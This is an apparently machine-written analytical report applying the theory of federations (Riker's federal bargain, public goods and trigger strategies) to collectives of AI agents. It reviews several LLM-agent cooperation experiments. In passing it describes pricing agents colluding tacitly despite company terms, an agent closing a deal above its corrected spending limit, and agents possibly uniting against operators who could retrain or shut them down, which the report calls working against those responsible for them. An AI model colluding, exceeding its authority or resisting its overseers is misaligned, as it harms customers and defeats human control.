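# Why federations form and hold together, and what this implies for collectives of AI agents

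## What a federation is, and who its members would be among AI agents

A federation is a union in which a center and its members each hold final authority over some matters. The center is the common government, and the members are the states, provinces or cantons. A charter, usually a written constitution, sets out what each may do. In the United States, Switzerland, Canada, India and Germany, for example, the central government typically handles defense and foreign policy, the members govern themselves in other fields, and neither side can change the division of powers alone.

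Federations have a mixed record. Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova (2004) point out in *Designing Federalism* that Americans settled the supremacy of federal over state law only through a civil war, that democracy in federal Nigeria failed repeatedly, and that Czechoslovakia broke up although its economic and ethnic conflicts were arguably milder than those of some federations that survived. This record raises two questions. Why would independent governments hand authority to a center? Once they have, why would the members keep contributing and the center stay within its limits, when either could often gain by cheating?

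William Riker, the American political scientist whose 1964 book shaped the modern debate, called the founding agreement a federal bargain and traced it to military threats. To explain what keeps a union together, Filippov and colleagues start from the fact that constitutional clauses cannot guarantee their own enforcement. A clause has no effect if politicians have no interest in obeying it. Much of the theory of federations is a search for self-enforcing rules, which every party has an incentive to obey without an outside enforcer.

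The same questions arise for AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. Companies already use them to negotiate with suppliers, book freight and set prices. As more companies do this, agents with different owners meet in places that no one owner controls. The owners could set up a common body with power over all the agents there. Like governments forming a federation, they would have to decide how much power to give it.

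### Federations and their neighbors

Riker's definition of a federation has three parts: two levels of government rule the same land and people, each level has at least one area in which it acts on its own authority, and some guarantee protects each level's autonomy in its own area.

The constitutional guarantee separates a federation from a unitary state, in which the central government holds final authority. A unitary state may leave a great deal to its regions, but its legislature can take it all back. Watts (1998), in *Federalism, Federal Political Systems, and Federations*, therefore distinguishes the two by the guarantee rather than by how much the regions do. Share of revenue alone would be a poor test. According to figures that Filippov and colleagues collected, governments below the national level accounted for 52% of all government revenue in Canada in 1997 and 6% in Belgium, and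 both countries are federations.

An alliance is an agreement to act together that creates no authority over its members. Each ally decides for itself whether the treaty obliges it to do anything. Immanuel Kant called his plan for perpetual peace a federation, but it was close to an alliance, because its states would not have had to submit to common laws or to a power that enforced them.

A confederation lies between an alliance and a federation. It has a center, but a weak one that depends on the member governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) lists the typical signs: members may lawfully leave, they can veto many decisions, they have only delegated their powers and can take them back, and the center has no taxes or voters of its own. The center's decisions also bind the member governments, not their citizens. The American states were a confederation before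 their present constitution took effect in 1789, and their center proved too weak to enforce laws, organize defense or secure trade between the states. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton proposed that the center enforce its own decisions and apply them directly to individuals. For Watts, a defining difference is that both levels of government in a federation act directly on citizens, while the center of a confederation deals with governments.

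Real cases don't always fit these categories. The European Union is basically a confederation with some features of a federation, and Spain gives its regions considerable autonomy without calling itself federal. Filippov and colleagues don't settle on a definition, arguing that every government leaves something to local authorities and every federation has some central control. Their point is fair, but Riker's criteria are still useful as questions to ask about any arrangement: what the center has the final say on, what the members have the final say on, and whether either can take that authority from the other.

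Those questions can also apply to members that aren't territories. In the early twentieth century, Karl Renner and Otto Bauer proposed self-government for cultural minorities who lived scattered among other peoples. Companies could also be members, and perhaps the agents themselves could be too.

### Agents and the companies answerable for them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines the kind of agent discussed here. Such an agent consists of a large language model, which is a system that learned from vast amounts of text to produce text, and software that runs the model in a loop. The model plans a step toward its task, acts through its tools, observes the result, and starts again. For example, a purchasing agent looks up suppliers, sends an offer, reads the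 reply and adjusts its next offer. A program that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. Words such as "plan" and "choose" describe what these systems do and don't imply human-like understanding or intent.

The members of a federation might be AI agents that choose for themselves whether to join. Researchers can study this choice by putting several agents in a game, offering them a common authority with the power to punish, and recording whether they accept it. Agents have also made somewhat similar choices outside the laboratory. In AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, agents from several companies share a digital environment. When people gave them the task of interacting with agents elsewhere, they built a public contact page with conventions for other agents to follow and listed themselves in agent registries. They ceded no authority to anyone,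 but they largely chose for themselves how to associate.

The other possibility is that companies choose for their agents. These companies can be developers, which train AI models or build agents, deployers, which run agents for their own purposes, or both. If a bank signs a charter that covers its agents, the bank is the member, so it negotiates the terms, pays the dues and answers for breaches. Its agents are then roughly like citizens in a political federation, because both the bank and the center can give them orders.

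Riker's definition fits companies better than agents. When companies are the members, two levels of authority govern the same agents, just as a state and a national government rule the same people. Agents that accept a common authority for themselves look more like individuals setting up a government than governments forming a union, because they have no one below them for two levels of authority to govern. One can still call the result a federation if each agent keeps the final say over some of its own decisions, and most of the reasoning about incentives still applies. Evidence is harder to transfer between the two cases, since an experiment in which agents vote for an authority is weak evidence of whether a company's board would do the same.

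The difference also matters because a member can keep a promise only if it controls what happens. Reid and colleagues use the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what an organization meant by an instruction and how its agent interpreted it while running. Between organizations, a plainer name for this is *commitment gap*. A company may sincerely agree to deal fairly, but its agent may then overstate the company's position to close a sale. Sellers in a marketplace may sign terms that prohibit price-fixing and tell their pricing agents only to maximize profit. The agents can still arrive at high prices without exchanging messages, because each one observes that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its increases. Simulations with language models have produced such collusion.

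Sometimes a company's decision fails to reach its agent. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer that authorizes its agent to spend \$20,000, realizes it meant \$10,000, and corrects the figure partway through a negotiation lasting several days. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. By then the seller has a commitment that the buyer cannot cancel alone.

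Employees ignore instructions too, but they can lose their jobs or be sued. Reid and colleagues note that neither deterrent works on an agent, whose identity may last no longer than its task, and that an agent doesn't automatically know an organization's standards of conduct. A federation therefore has to sanction the company, in the hope that it will restrain its agents better, or physically limit what the agents can do. A theory of federation that assumes members control their own conduct needs a larger adjustment for companies than it did for governments.

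### Where a common authority could exist, and what it could do

How much common authority is possible depends on where agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two agents dealing with each other.

Under *singular governance*, one organization governs every agent in the system, as when an insurer runs its own chain of agents to process claims. The organization can change any of them without anyone else's consent, including when they fail together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that such failures can happen even when each agent is safe on its own, for instance because the agents reinforce each other's errors.

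In *federated governance*, several organizations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. Each organization governs its own agents, and none governs the whole. Fraud detection across banks is a natural use. In 2025 Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, ran a trial in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data.

In *open environments*, agents meet strangers on public infrastructure with no governing body, so it is safest to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. Organizations can still adopt common standards, but these bind only those who adopt them.

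An organization's tier depends on where it deploys its agents, and it can misjudge which tier it is in. For example, a company that built a service agent for human customers is no longer under singular governance once a customer sends their own agent.

The federated tier is broader than federation in Riker's sense. It includes both rules that participants agree among themselves and rules that one mediating party sets, as Amazon does for sellers in its marketplace. A marketplace owner who can rewrite the terms at will resembles a unitary state that has delegated some decisions to its regions. Sellers decide a good deal for themselves, but only as long as the owner permits. Companies that only promise each other to supervise their agents have formed an alliance. A federation needs a common body that has the final say on some matters and cannot take away the companies' remaining powers.

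Those final powers might be the controls that Reid and colleagues propose for the federated tier, each of which would require a member to give something up.

| Power | What the center would do | What a member would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Tie every agent to a company that answers for it | The option of sending in agents under new or false names |
| Shared logs | Keep a tamper-evident record of dealings between agents | Sole control of the evidence about its agents |
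| Monitoring | Watch the whole population for patterns that no one company can see | Some secrecy about how its agents trade |
| Usage limits | Set quotas or prices for a resource that all agents draw on | The decision on how much its agents use |
| Sanctions | Slow down, suspend or exclude agents that break the rules | Secure access to the market |
| Dispute settlement | Name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods | The last word on whether its agent kept a bargain |

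A center can exercise several of these powers in two ways, and the choice recalls Madison and Hamilton's argument. It can bind the companies by contract and ask them to restrain their agents, or it can build the rule into the shared infrastructure, for example by metering a common service and cutting off any agent that reaches its quota. For that one rule, a meter largely closes the commitment gap that a contract leaves open, because it works however the agent interprets its instructions. But the center could also use the meter to cut off a member for other reasons. The powers that make the center effective therefore also increase the danger of encroachment, in which the center takes authority or resources that the charter leaves to members.

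### Ten companies and a fraud monitor

A simple example can illustrate most of the theory. Ten companies run agents that trade in one marketplace. In each period, say a month, every company can pay one unit of money toward shared fraud monitoring. The monitoring protects all ten, including any that did not pay, because a swindler removed from the marketplace can no longer cheat any of them there.

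Suppose each unit paid saves every company 0.3 units in fraud losses. A payment of one unit then saves the group three units in total. If all ten companies pay one unit, each saves three units, for a net gain of two, whereas if nobody pays, nobody gains anything. But a company that stops paying while the other nine continue still saves 2.7 units and spends nothing, so it gains 2.7 units instead of two. Every company has this same incentive to stop. Failing to contribute while benefiting from what others provide is called shirking, and a situation in which contributing helps the group but each player does better by leaving it to others is called a public goods game.

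An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If the companies play only once, the equilibrium is that nobody pays, even though all ten would prefer that everybody paid. The term describes the players' incentives and doesn't imply that the result is good.

Repetition changes the incentives. Each company might adopt a *trigger strategy*, paying as long as everyone else has paid and stopping for good once anyone fails to. A company that shirked would then gain 0.7 units this month (2.7 instead of 2), but lose the 2 units it could have had in every later month.

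Whether the future loss outweighs the present gain depends on the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next period relative to this one. At 0.9, a unit next month is worth 0.9 units today, and a unit in two months is worth 0.81. Near zero, the future hardly counts and the threat deters almost no one. If the companies are patient enough, universal payment becomes self-enforcing, meaning that it is an equilibrium without an outside enforcer. Universal refusal is still an equilibrium, because a company that expects nobody else to pay has no reason to start. Since both outcomes are equilibria, the theory can explain how cooperation lasts but not how it began.

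The two kinds of member differ in how much future business they have to lose. A company that expects to trade in the marketplace for years has a lot. An agent that exists for one transaction may have none, unless its instructions or training make it act as if it did. If the agent can return under a new name, which Reid and colleagues warn can happen where nothing ties identities to owners, the other members cannot direct their punishment at it. A known end date weakens cooperation even among members who value future business. No threat of punishment remains in the last month, and once everyone expects shirking then, the threat loses its force in the month before as well.

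The trigger strategy also assumes that the companies can see who paid and that a missed payment was deliberate. The commitment gap undermines the second assumption, because a company may intend to pay but miss a payment when its agent misreads the payment rule. The other nine can't distinguish this from shirking, so under the strict trigger strategy the monitoring ends for good. Milder versions stop payments for only a few months, which makes errors less harmful but also weakens the penalty for shirking.

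## Common threats as a reason to unite

Riker's federal bargain is an exchange between politicians who all expect to gain from it. Aspiring national leaders offer it to bring more territory under one government. The leaders of the smaller units accept it and give up part of their independence.

*Comparative Federalism* (Burgess, 2006) sets out the two conditions that Riker attached to this exchange in 1964. Under the *expansion condition*, the politicians who make the offer want to extend their control peacefully, usually to meet an outside military or diplomatic threat or to prepare for aggression of their own. Under the *military condition*, the politicians who accept want protection from such a threat or a share of the gains from that aggression.

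A government with more territory can pay for a bigger army. An ambitious government could acquire that territory by conquest, and Filippov and colleagues quote Riker's remark that federation is the main alternative to empire for putting large areas under one government. Where conquest would take too many resources, the government needs its neighbors' consent, so it offers them a place in a common government and leaves them some powers. Their leaders would normally refuse to give up authority they already hold, but a serious threat changes that because they may lose all of it to an invader if they stay outside.

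Riker claimed that no federation forms without both conditions. This is a weaker claim than saying that governments federate whenever the conditions hold. He checked his claim against 18 federations that existed at the time and nine that had failed, and concluded that it was right.

After looking at Nigeria, East Africa and Malaysia, the British political scientist Antony Birch soon proposed adding a desire to deter internal threats, such as a revolt that one province could not suppress by itself. Riker accepted the addition in a 1975 chapter. According to Wikisum's *Riker*, a set of graduate students' notes on that chapter, the revised hypothesis is that every successful founding involves a significant external or internal threat, or an opportunity for aggression, that only a bigger government can deal with. Riker also considered two other features that every federation since 1787 had shared,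 an earlier federation to imitate and a previous association among the members. He rejected both as requirements because the United States had formed without a model to copy, and nobody had given a logical reason why a previous association should be necessary.

Riker thought the politicians who tried to build a West Indian federation, or to keep Singapore in Malaysia, had wasted their effort because the conditions for federation were absent. He also predicted that the European Economic Community would not become a federation unless a significant threat appeared. This prediction has not clearly failed, because the European Union still resembles a confederation more than a federation. Wikisum calls it flatly wrong, since European integration deepened after the Soviet threat had gone, and Riker would have had trouble explaining how far integration went for economic reasons.

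### Are threats too common to explain anything?

Critics mainly objected that the hypothesis was nearly empty. Burgess reports two of the harshest responses. S. Rufus Davis argued that every community that joins another to gain strength is thinking about security, so finding this motive when a federation forms is a truism. Preston King added that a historian can always play up a threat where a federation formed and play it down where one failed. King also thought Birch's amendment made the problem worse. If governments may federate out of fear of outsiders or of each other, almost any fear fits the hypothesis, and fear of each other is also a good reason to stay apart.

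Riker can partly answer this objection. He claims that a threat or an opportunity for aggression is necessary for a federation to form, so the many cases where one was present and no federation formed don't refute him. Only a federation that formed without either would.

But if threats are common, Riker could have found one in all 27 of his cases by chance. If 95% of neighboring governments faced something a historian could call a threat, whether or not they federated, the probability of that would be about 25% (0.95^27). His sample also contains only unions that formed. It could have revealed a union that formed without a threat, which would have shown that threats are not necessary, but it cannot show how often threatened governments federate. Measuring that would require a definition of "threat" fixed in advance and a list of threatened neighbors that stayed apart.

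The 1975 wording is stricter because it requires a threat that only a bigger government can deal with. Canada fits it poorly. Riker pointed out that the United States briefly seemed an immediate danger in the 1860s, when the Canadian federation formed. Burgess accepts that historians usually list this danger among the causes, but argues that federation offered almost no improvement in local defense. The politicians of Upper Canada, now Ontario, mainly wanted to escape a political deadlock in the province they shared with Lower Canada, now Quebec.

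Switzerland fits better, since its federal constitution of 1848 followed a civil war in which the Protestant cantons defeated seven Catholic ones that had tried to secede. The cantons also worried about pressure from foreign powers, and business interests wanted to remove trade barriers between cantons. Burgess concludes that the internal threat may explain why the Swiss restored their union, but not why they made it a federation. Their earlier history supports this, because threats had kept them allied or confederated for more than five centuries without turning them into a federation. Three Alpine communities formed a defensive league against the Habsburgs in 1291, and the confederation that grew out of it survived four religious wars among its own members.

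Nigeria is the most awkward case for Riker, who attributed its federation in 1954 to the ambitions of Kwame Nkrumah, the leader of Ghana. Babalola (2013), in *The origins of Nigerian federalism*, finds this inadequate and points instead to forces inside Nigeria that pulled its regions together and pushed them apart. The timing supports Babalola. In 1954 Ghana, then called the Gold Coast, was still a British colony, as was Nigeria, and the British government was redrawing Nigeria's constitution for its own reasons. In May 1953 Oliver Lyttelton, the colonial secretary, told the House of Commons that the three regions could not work together effectively in such a close federation. He said that they needed more autonomy and that the center had to lose some of its powers to intervene (Hansard, 1953).

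In Riker's bargain, independent governments give up authority to a center, but in Nigeria a center was giving up authority to its regions. The hypothesis can still hold if the regions' distrust of each other counts as one of Birch's internal threats. However, this is exactly the argument King objected to, since the same distrust led to a looser union.

Riker's method can be defended even if his threat hypothesis is wrong. Volden (2004), in *Origin, Operation, and Significance*, credits him with bringing a scientific approach to the study of federations as well as with particular claims about them. The approach explains a constitution by asking what each politician involved stood to gain or lose. The gain could be safety, trade or an end to deadlock, so a federation that formed without a military threat could still be explained this way, even though it would refute Riker's hypothesis.

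Burgess notes that it is often impossible to say who offered the bargain and who accepted it, because provincial officials may also hope to become national leaders, and members of one party or church may sit on both sides. We also rarely know what the negotiators really believed. These problems with the method are serious if an explanation requires two distinct camps, but they matter less if it assumes only that each negotiator compared the union with the alternatives. On that assumption, the historical cases support at most the claim that a common threat is one of several things that can make a union worth its drawbacks.

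### Why some threatened governments only ally

Even where a threat clearly led governments to act together, Riker's conditions do not explain why they chose a federation. Britain and the Soviet Union fought Hitler together without considering a common government. In *Alliances Versus Federations* (1994), Niou and Ordeshook asked when states in danger would go further than an alliance.

In this model, each state starts with economic and military resources. It values economic resources for themselves, but military strength only for countering threats. A state can turn wealth into arms by consuming less. Alliances are self-enforcing, so they last only as long as each ally prefers to stay. A federation serves the same purpose, but a higher authority holds it together, and each member loses some sovereignty.

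Niou and Ordeshook assume that states federate only if two conditions hold. First, alliances must work too poorly, either because no division of the states into alliances is stable, or because a stable division exists but the states would do better under an unstable one. Second, membership must give each state more than its *security value*, which is what it can guarantee itself whatever the others do, even after subtracting the value of the sovereignty it gives up.

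An example made up for this report shows how alliances can fail. Three equally strong states have 100 units of wealth each, and any two can defeat the third and take everything it has. If A and B ally against C and split the gains, each ends up with 150. But C, which would otherwise be left with nothing, can offer A 90 of B's 100 units to change sides. A would then have 190 and C 110. That gives B a reason to offer C a better deal, and so on. No alliance is stable, and neither is having no alliances, since any two states can gain by forming one. Now suppose that each state could protect 40 units on its own, and that joining a federation whose center could prevent all such attacks would mean giving up sovereignty worth 20 units. Each state would keep the equivalent of 80 units in the federation, twice what it could guarantee itself outside.

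A large threat can also make states less likely to federate. If an invader will certainly defeat any state that fights alone, no ally dares to desert, and the alliance holds without a central authority. Very dangerous enemies may therefore produce solid alliances but no federations. This would help explain why so many wartime coalitions never became unions.

Even loyal allies may leave most of the fighting to each other. Niou and Zeigler's *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (2019) models this by letting each player divide its resources between production and arms. A side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms, and the winners take the resources the losers did not spend on arms. The table applies these formulas to three equal players who together own one unit of resources. Its last row adds a center that sets the allies' arms spending to maximize their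 joint payoff.

| Arrangement | Spending per ally | Spending by the third player | Chance that the allies win | Expected payoff per ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone fights alone | 0.222 | 0.222 | 33% for each player | 0.111 |
| Two players ally | 0.099 | 0.247 | 44% | 0.123 |
| Two players ally under a center | 0.125 | 0.250 | 50% | 0.125 |

The two allies have twice the third player's resources, yet they win less than half the time, because each relies on the other to pay for the arms. The center corrects this shirking, but it raises each ally's expected payoff by only about 1%, which almost any loss of sovereignty would outweigh. Shirking alone therefore does not justify a federation, although a center could be worth much more if the players were unequal or fought in a different way.

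Niou and Zeigler find that rivalry inside an alliance also reduces shirking. Allies who expect to fight each other later arm more heavily now, which improves their chances against the common enemy, but the alliance may not survive their rivalry.

The enemy can also influence whether governments merge. *Trilateral politics in hierarchy, war, and state formation* (McDonald and Galambos, 2024) includes the potential attacker as a third player. One political unit offers to merge with another, which accepts or refuses, and the third player then decides whether to attack the unit that received the offer. A merger combines the two armies, but the unit that joins loses its say over national policy and pays higher taxes. The further its political aims are from those of the governing group, the less it benefits from the common army.

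McDonald and Galambos randomly generated thousands of artificial worlds that differed in features such as ideology, population and the cost of war, and worked out what the players would do in each. Mergers prompted by the threat of attack were 2.5 to 5 times as common as mergers for economic gain. In a version where the joining unit ignored the possible attacker, mergers tended to be less common and wars more common.

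This supports part of Riker's argument, since it shows how a third party can make a weak government accept terms it would otherwise refuse. The ratio deserves less weight because it describes invented worlds rather than historical frequencies. Defense is the only public good in those worlds, so the economic gains come mainly from producing security together, not from trade. The players also cannot choose a simple alliance. Most importantly, the unit that joins keeps no final authority over anything, so the result is closer to a unitary state than to a federation. A threat may push governments together without determining what kind of union they form. In the nineteenth century, for example, Germany unified as a federation and Italy as a unitary state.

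### When the threat fades

An alliance against a common enemy has little to hold it together once the enemy is gone. The Ottoman Empire allied with Russia in 1833 because it needed help against Egypt. Niou and Zeigler note that the two powers had already fought at least ten wars against each other, and that they fought three more over the next 81 years. Several Gulf states financed Iraq's war against Iran in the 1980s, and in 1990 Iraq invaded one of them, Kuwait.

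Riker expected federations to be vulnerable too. His 1975 chapter implies that a federation breaks up only when no significant threat remains. This is again only a necessary condition, so a federation can survive without a threat. Canada has long outlived any danger of an American invasion. Something other than the original threat must then be giving the members a reason to stay, or making it hard for them to leave.

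The ten companies with a shared fraud monitor show how fading danger affects cooperation. Each unit that a company pays saves every company an amount *m*. If all ten pay one unit a month, each gains 10*m* − 1 per month. Under the trigger strategy, a company that shirks gains 9*m* in the first month and nothing afterwards. Payment by all ten is self-enforcing if the discount factor is at least (1 − *m*) / (9*m*).

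With *m* at 0.3, as in the original example, a discount factor of 0.26 is enough. If fraud becomes half as common and *m* falls to 0.15, the companies need a discount factor of 0.63. At 0.12 they need 0.81, although each would still gain 0.2 units a month if everyone paid. Once *m* drops to 0.1, the monitor is no longer worth its cost. So voluntary cooperation among moderately patient companies can collapse while the danger still justifies a joint defense.

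A center with the power to collect dues could keep the monitor running through that last stretch. It could also keep collecting after *m* has fallen below 0.1, when the members would be better off without it. Governments that federate against a temporary danger take on this risk, because the authority they create does not disappear when the danger does. An alliance avoids this problem because its members can easily leave.

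### What could threaten agents in common

For companies that run agents, the nearest equivalent of an invading army is an attacker who targets many of them at once. A swindler who has deceived one company's purchasing agent can try the same trick on the next. Sharing warnings may be enough defense, and it requires only an alliance. A center becomes more useful when the attacker can return under new names, or when one careless company gives the attacker access to all the others. Under Riker's stricter condition, a threat is a reason for a center only if the members cannot deal with it separately or through promises.

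A rival group could also bring members together. Companies in one marketplace might unite to compete with another marketplace, much as Riker's politicians united against a hostile neighbor. His theory also includes the opportunity for aggression as a reason to unite. Similarly, sellers could create a common authority to force up prices, which would meet Riker's conditions but harm their customers.

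The threat might instead be the loss of something everyone uses, such as a shared computing service that fails when agents overload it. The incentives resemble those of common defense even without an enemy, since each member benefits when the others limit their use. Companies may also see regulation as a threat.

If the members of a federation were AI agents, their common threats could include their own operators, who can retrain, restrict or shut them down. Agents that united against this threat would be working against the people responsible for them. Companies that want their agents to cooperate therefore have good reason not to present human control as the common enemy.

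### Rival teams and shared losses in experiments

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tests whether rivalry between groups makes agents more cooperative. The idea comes from research on humans, which suggests that repeated interaction and group competition increase cooperation more together than either does alone.

Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two cooperators earned three points each, and two defectors earned one each. If only one defected, the defector earned five points and the cooperator earned none. Tonini and Galke called the moves "action a" and "action b" so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the agents' choices.

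Six copies of one model took part in each tournament. In the repetition-only version, every agent played a match of several rounds against each of the others and tried to maximize its own score. In the rivalry-only version, the agents formed two teams of three and played only against the other team. In the combined version, the agents were on teams but played teammates as well as opponents. Tonini and Galke ran each version five times with each of three small open models. The table gives the share of cooperative moves.

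| Model | Repetition only | Rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Cogito | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Phi4 and Qwen3 cooperated most in the combined version, by margins larger than the statistical uncertainty, and mainly with their own teammates. Cogito cooperated most under rivalry alone, but it also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so its moves may not reflect much strategy.

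The instructions explain a good part of this result. Agents in the rivalry version had instructions to aim for the highest group score, and those in the combined version for the highest group and personal scores. Two teammates earn six points for the team if both cooperate, five if one defects, and two if both defect. An agent aiming for a high team score should therefore always cooperate with a teammate, whether or not a rival team exists. Matches between teammates made up six of the 15 matches in the combined version and none of the nine in the rivalry version, so the design alone was likely to produce some increase.

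Tonini and Galke did not run a version with a group goal and no rivals, which would have separated the effects of the two. The first moves of each match are slightly more informative, because the agents did not yet know whom they were facing. Phi4 cooperated on 43% of first moves in the combined version and 29% in each of the others. Qwen3 showed a similar but smaller difference. Yet two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates, so the group goal still gave it some reason to cooperate with an unknown opponent. The experiment also differs from Riker's theory, in which the threat makes members care about the group's success, because the prompt had already given the agents that goal.

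If danger drives cooperation, agents should contribute more as the danger grows. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by varying the danger. Six agents started with 40 units each and could contribute zero, two or four units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, there was a known probability that a catastrophe would destroy all their remaining savings.

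If each player pays an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 units for certain. A player who pays nothing keeps 40 units but loses them if the catastrophe strikes. On average, paying is better for the group only when the probability of catastrophe exceeds one half. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target in half of their games when the probability was 90%, and in none when it was 10%.

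Four of the five models paid about 20 units at every positive level of risk. More surprisingly, four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and their money could not protect anything. In that case, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid about 20 units each, Qwen3-235B paid 18, Grok 4.20 paid more than 37, and GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing. Caution cannot explain paying at zero risk, though it might lead a player to pay the same amount at every positive level.

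The wording of the instructions affected contributions more than the level of risk did. When Huynh and colleagues told the agents that only their own final payoff counted, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost nothing at zero risk but about 20 units at a risk of only 10%. Under this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly adjusted to the level of risk, contributing about eight units at 10% and 20 at 90%. Several models could correctly identify the strategy with the higher payoff at a given risk, but then contributed the same amount regardless.

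So cooperation among agents in danger is weak evidence that the danger caused it. Habitual cooperation is not a reliable defense either. Qwen3-235B usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when one copy of Qwen3-235B joined five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the group reached it in 11 of 30 games.

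In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) placed 25 agents in a virtual town, split them into two groups and let them interact for three simulated days. They continually inserted statements into the agents' perceptions and memories. Some described the other group as a threat to an agent's safety and resources, while others concerned the agent's values and traditions.

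Beliefs about physical danger and lost resources increased hostile acts against the other group. Beliefs about threatened values had about half that effect, and added nothing when the agents already believed they were physically threatened. Friendly contact between the groups, which arose without prompting, was followed by less hostility. For federation, the finding is mainly a warning that agents that see each other as the danger may fight rather than unite, as King's point about mutual fear suggests. A few sentences of text were enough to create the threat, so someone who wanted to divide a group of agents could try the same method.

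Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, cites this simulation among studies that do not separate the effect of a group label from the effect of shared history. Chen put eight agents into two arbitrarily named groups, had them share out points for ten rounds, and then tested whom they favored. When the agents had nothing to lose by giving points away, many models strongly favored their own group based on its name alone. When they could keep the points instead, this effect fell from about six points out of ten to about two, and what they had seen their group do mattered more. In all 15 OpenAI models tested, favoritism disappeared or nearly disappeared if the recorded history showed equal sharing, and it reversed if the history showed the agent's own group favoring the other group.

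By this account, agents become loyal to their group only after seeing its members treat each other well, so a rival alone is not enough. Such loyalty could also outlast a threat. Chen gave agents 2,304 free offers to change groups, including the chance to join a richer one. Agents on eight of the 15 models accepted none, and those on six others accepted at most 10%. Agents on the stronger models mostly stayed even when the richer group invited them.

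### Cooperation without a center

The agents in these experiments could contribute, defect, attack or change groups, but they could not give anyone authority over themselves, which is the step Riker's theory concerns. An agent that contributes its share in a crisis is still free to stop, as Qwen3-235B did in the tenth round, and an agent that favors its teammates has not agreed to obey them. The results therefore cannot show whether a threat makes agents more willing to accept a central authority.

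The game that Huynh and colleagues used could be adapted to test whether a common threat leads AI agents to unite. Before the first round, the agents would choose between acting independently, promising each other to contribute, and creating a center that collects the contributions itself. Choosing the center would have to involve a sacrifice, such as paying a fee or giving up control over part of their savings. Riker's argument implies that more agents would choose the center as the risk of catastrophe rises, while Niou and Ordeshook's implies that they would do so only where promises fail. Lowering the risk halfway through and letting the agents choose again would show whether they still wanted the center once the danger had eased.

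## When members need a central authority

Even when a group gains a great deal from cooperation, an alliance is enough if every member has enough reason to keep its promises. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, therefore begin their theory of federations with a game that has no central authority. Like Niou and Ordeshook, they argue that independent states have a reason to federate only where simpler cooperation fails.

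### Cooperation without a center

In each period of the game, *n* members each contribute one unit or shirk. The total is multiplied by *θ* (theta) and divided equally among all members, including those who contributed nothing. The group gains from each contribution because *θ* is larger than 1, but *θ* is smaller than *n*, so a member gets back less than one unit from its own contribution.

The ten companies with a shared fraud monitor were playing this game with *θ* = 3, because each unit paid saved the group three units.

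Suppose all members follow the trigger strategy. A member that keeps paying earns *θ* − 1 in every period. With a discount factor of *δ* (delta), one unit in every period from now on is worth 1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *δ*). Loyalty is therefore worth (*θ* − 1)/(1 − *δ*). A member that shirks receives its share of the other members' payments once, *θ*(*n* − 1)/*n*, and nothing afterwards. Cooperation lasts if loyalty is worth at least as much:

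(*θ* − 1)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *θ*(*n* − 1)/*n*

Solving this for the discount factor gives

*δ* ≥ (*n* − *θ*)/(*θ*(*n* − 1))

and solving it for the number of members gives the largest group that can cooperate:

*n*\* = *θ*(1 − *δ*)/(1 − *θδ*)

The last formula applies only when *θδ* is below 1. Otherwise a group of any size can cooperate.

With *θ* at 3 and a discount factor of 0.25, the largest group that can hold together has nine members. At that size, loyalty and shirking are both worth 2.67 units. If a tenth company joins, shirking is worth 2.7 while loyalty stays at 2.67, so the arrangement breaks down. This happens even if the newcomer is as honest as the others, because a shirker now bears a tenth of the damage it does instead of a ninth.

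The nine cannot let the tenth company benefit without contributing, either, because each of them would then earn 1.7 units a month, worth 2.27 in total, but could get 2.4 by shirking once. They would have to exclude the tenth company from the benefits, which is difficult with a shared fraud monitor.

Permanent punishment is a useful test because it is the harshest threat that members would actually carry out. If cooperation fails under this threat, it also fails under milder ones. In practice the threat may be weaker, because all ten companies would be better off if they agreed to resume cooperating, and a company that expects such an agreement has less to fear from shirking.

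Size limits the group only when members discount the future heavily. The limit is six members at a discount factor of 0.2 and 21 at 0.3, but there is no limit from one third upwards. An established company that discounts the future by 10% a year has a monthly discount factor of about 0.99. If such companies could see who had paid, hundreds of them could maintain the monitor by threats alone. The case for a center must therefore rest mainly on the possibility that members cannot see who shirks, or that some of them have very little to lose in the future.

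### When shirking is hard to see

Suppose fraud losses vary so much from month to month that the other companies discover a shirker only one time in ten. Shirking still brings an extra 0.7 units, but the expected punishment is a tenth of what it was. The ten companies now need a discount factor of 0.78 instead of 0.26. If they discover only one case in a hundred, they need 0.97.

False alarms do as much harm. If each company's payment accidentally fails to arrive 1% of the time, there is a 10% chance each month that at least one of the ten seems to have shirked. Under the strict trigger strategy, the monitoring would last less than a year on average. With 100 companies, the monthly chance is 63%.

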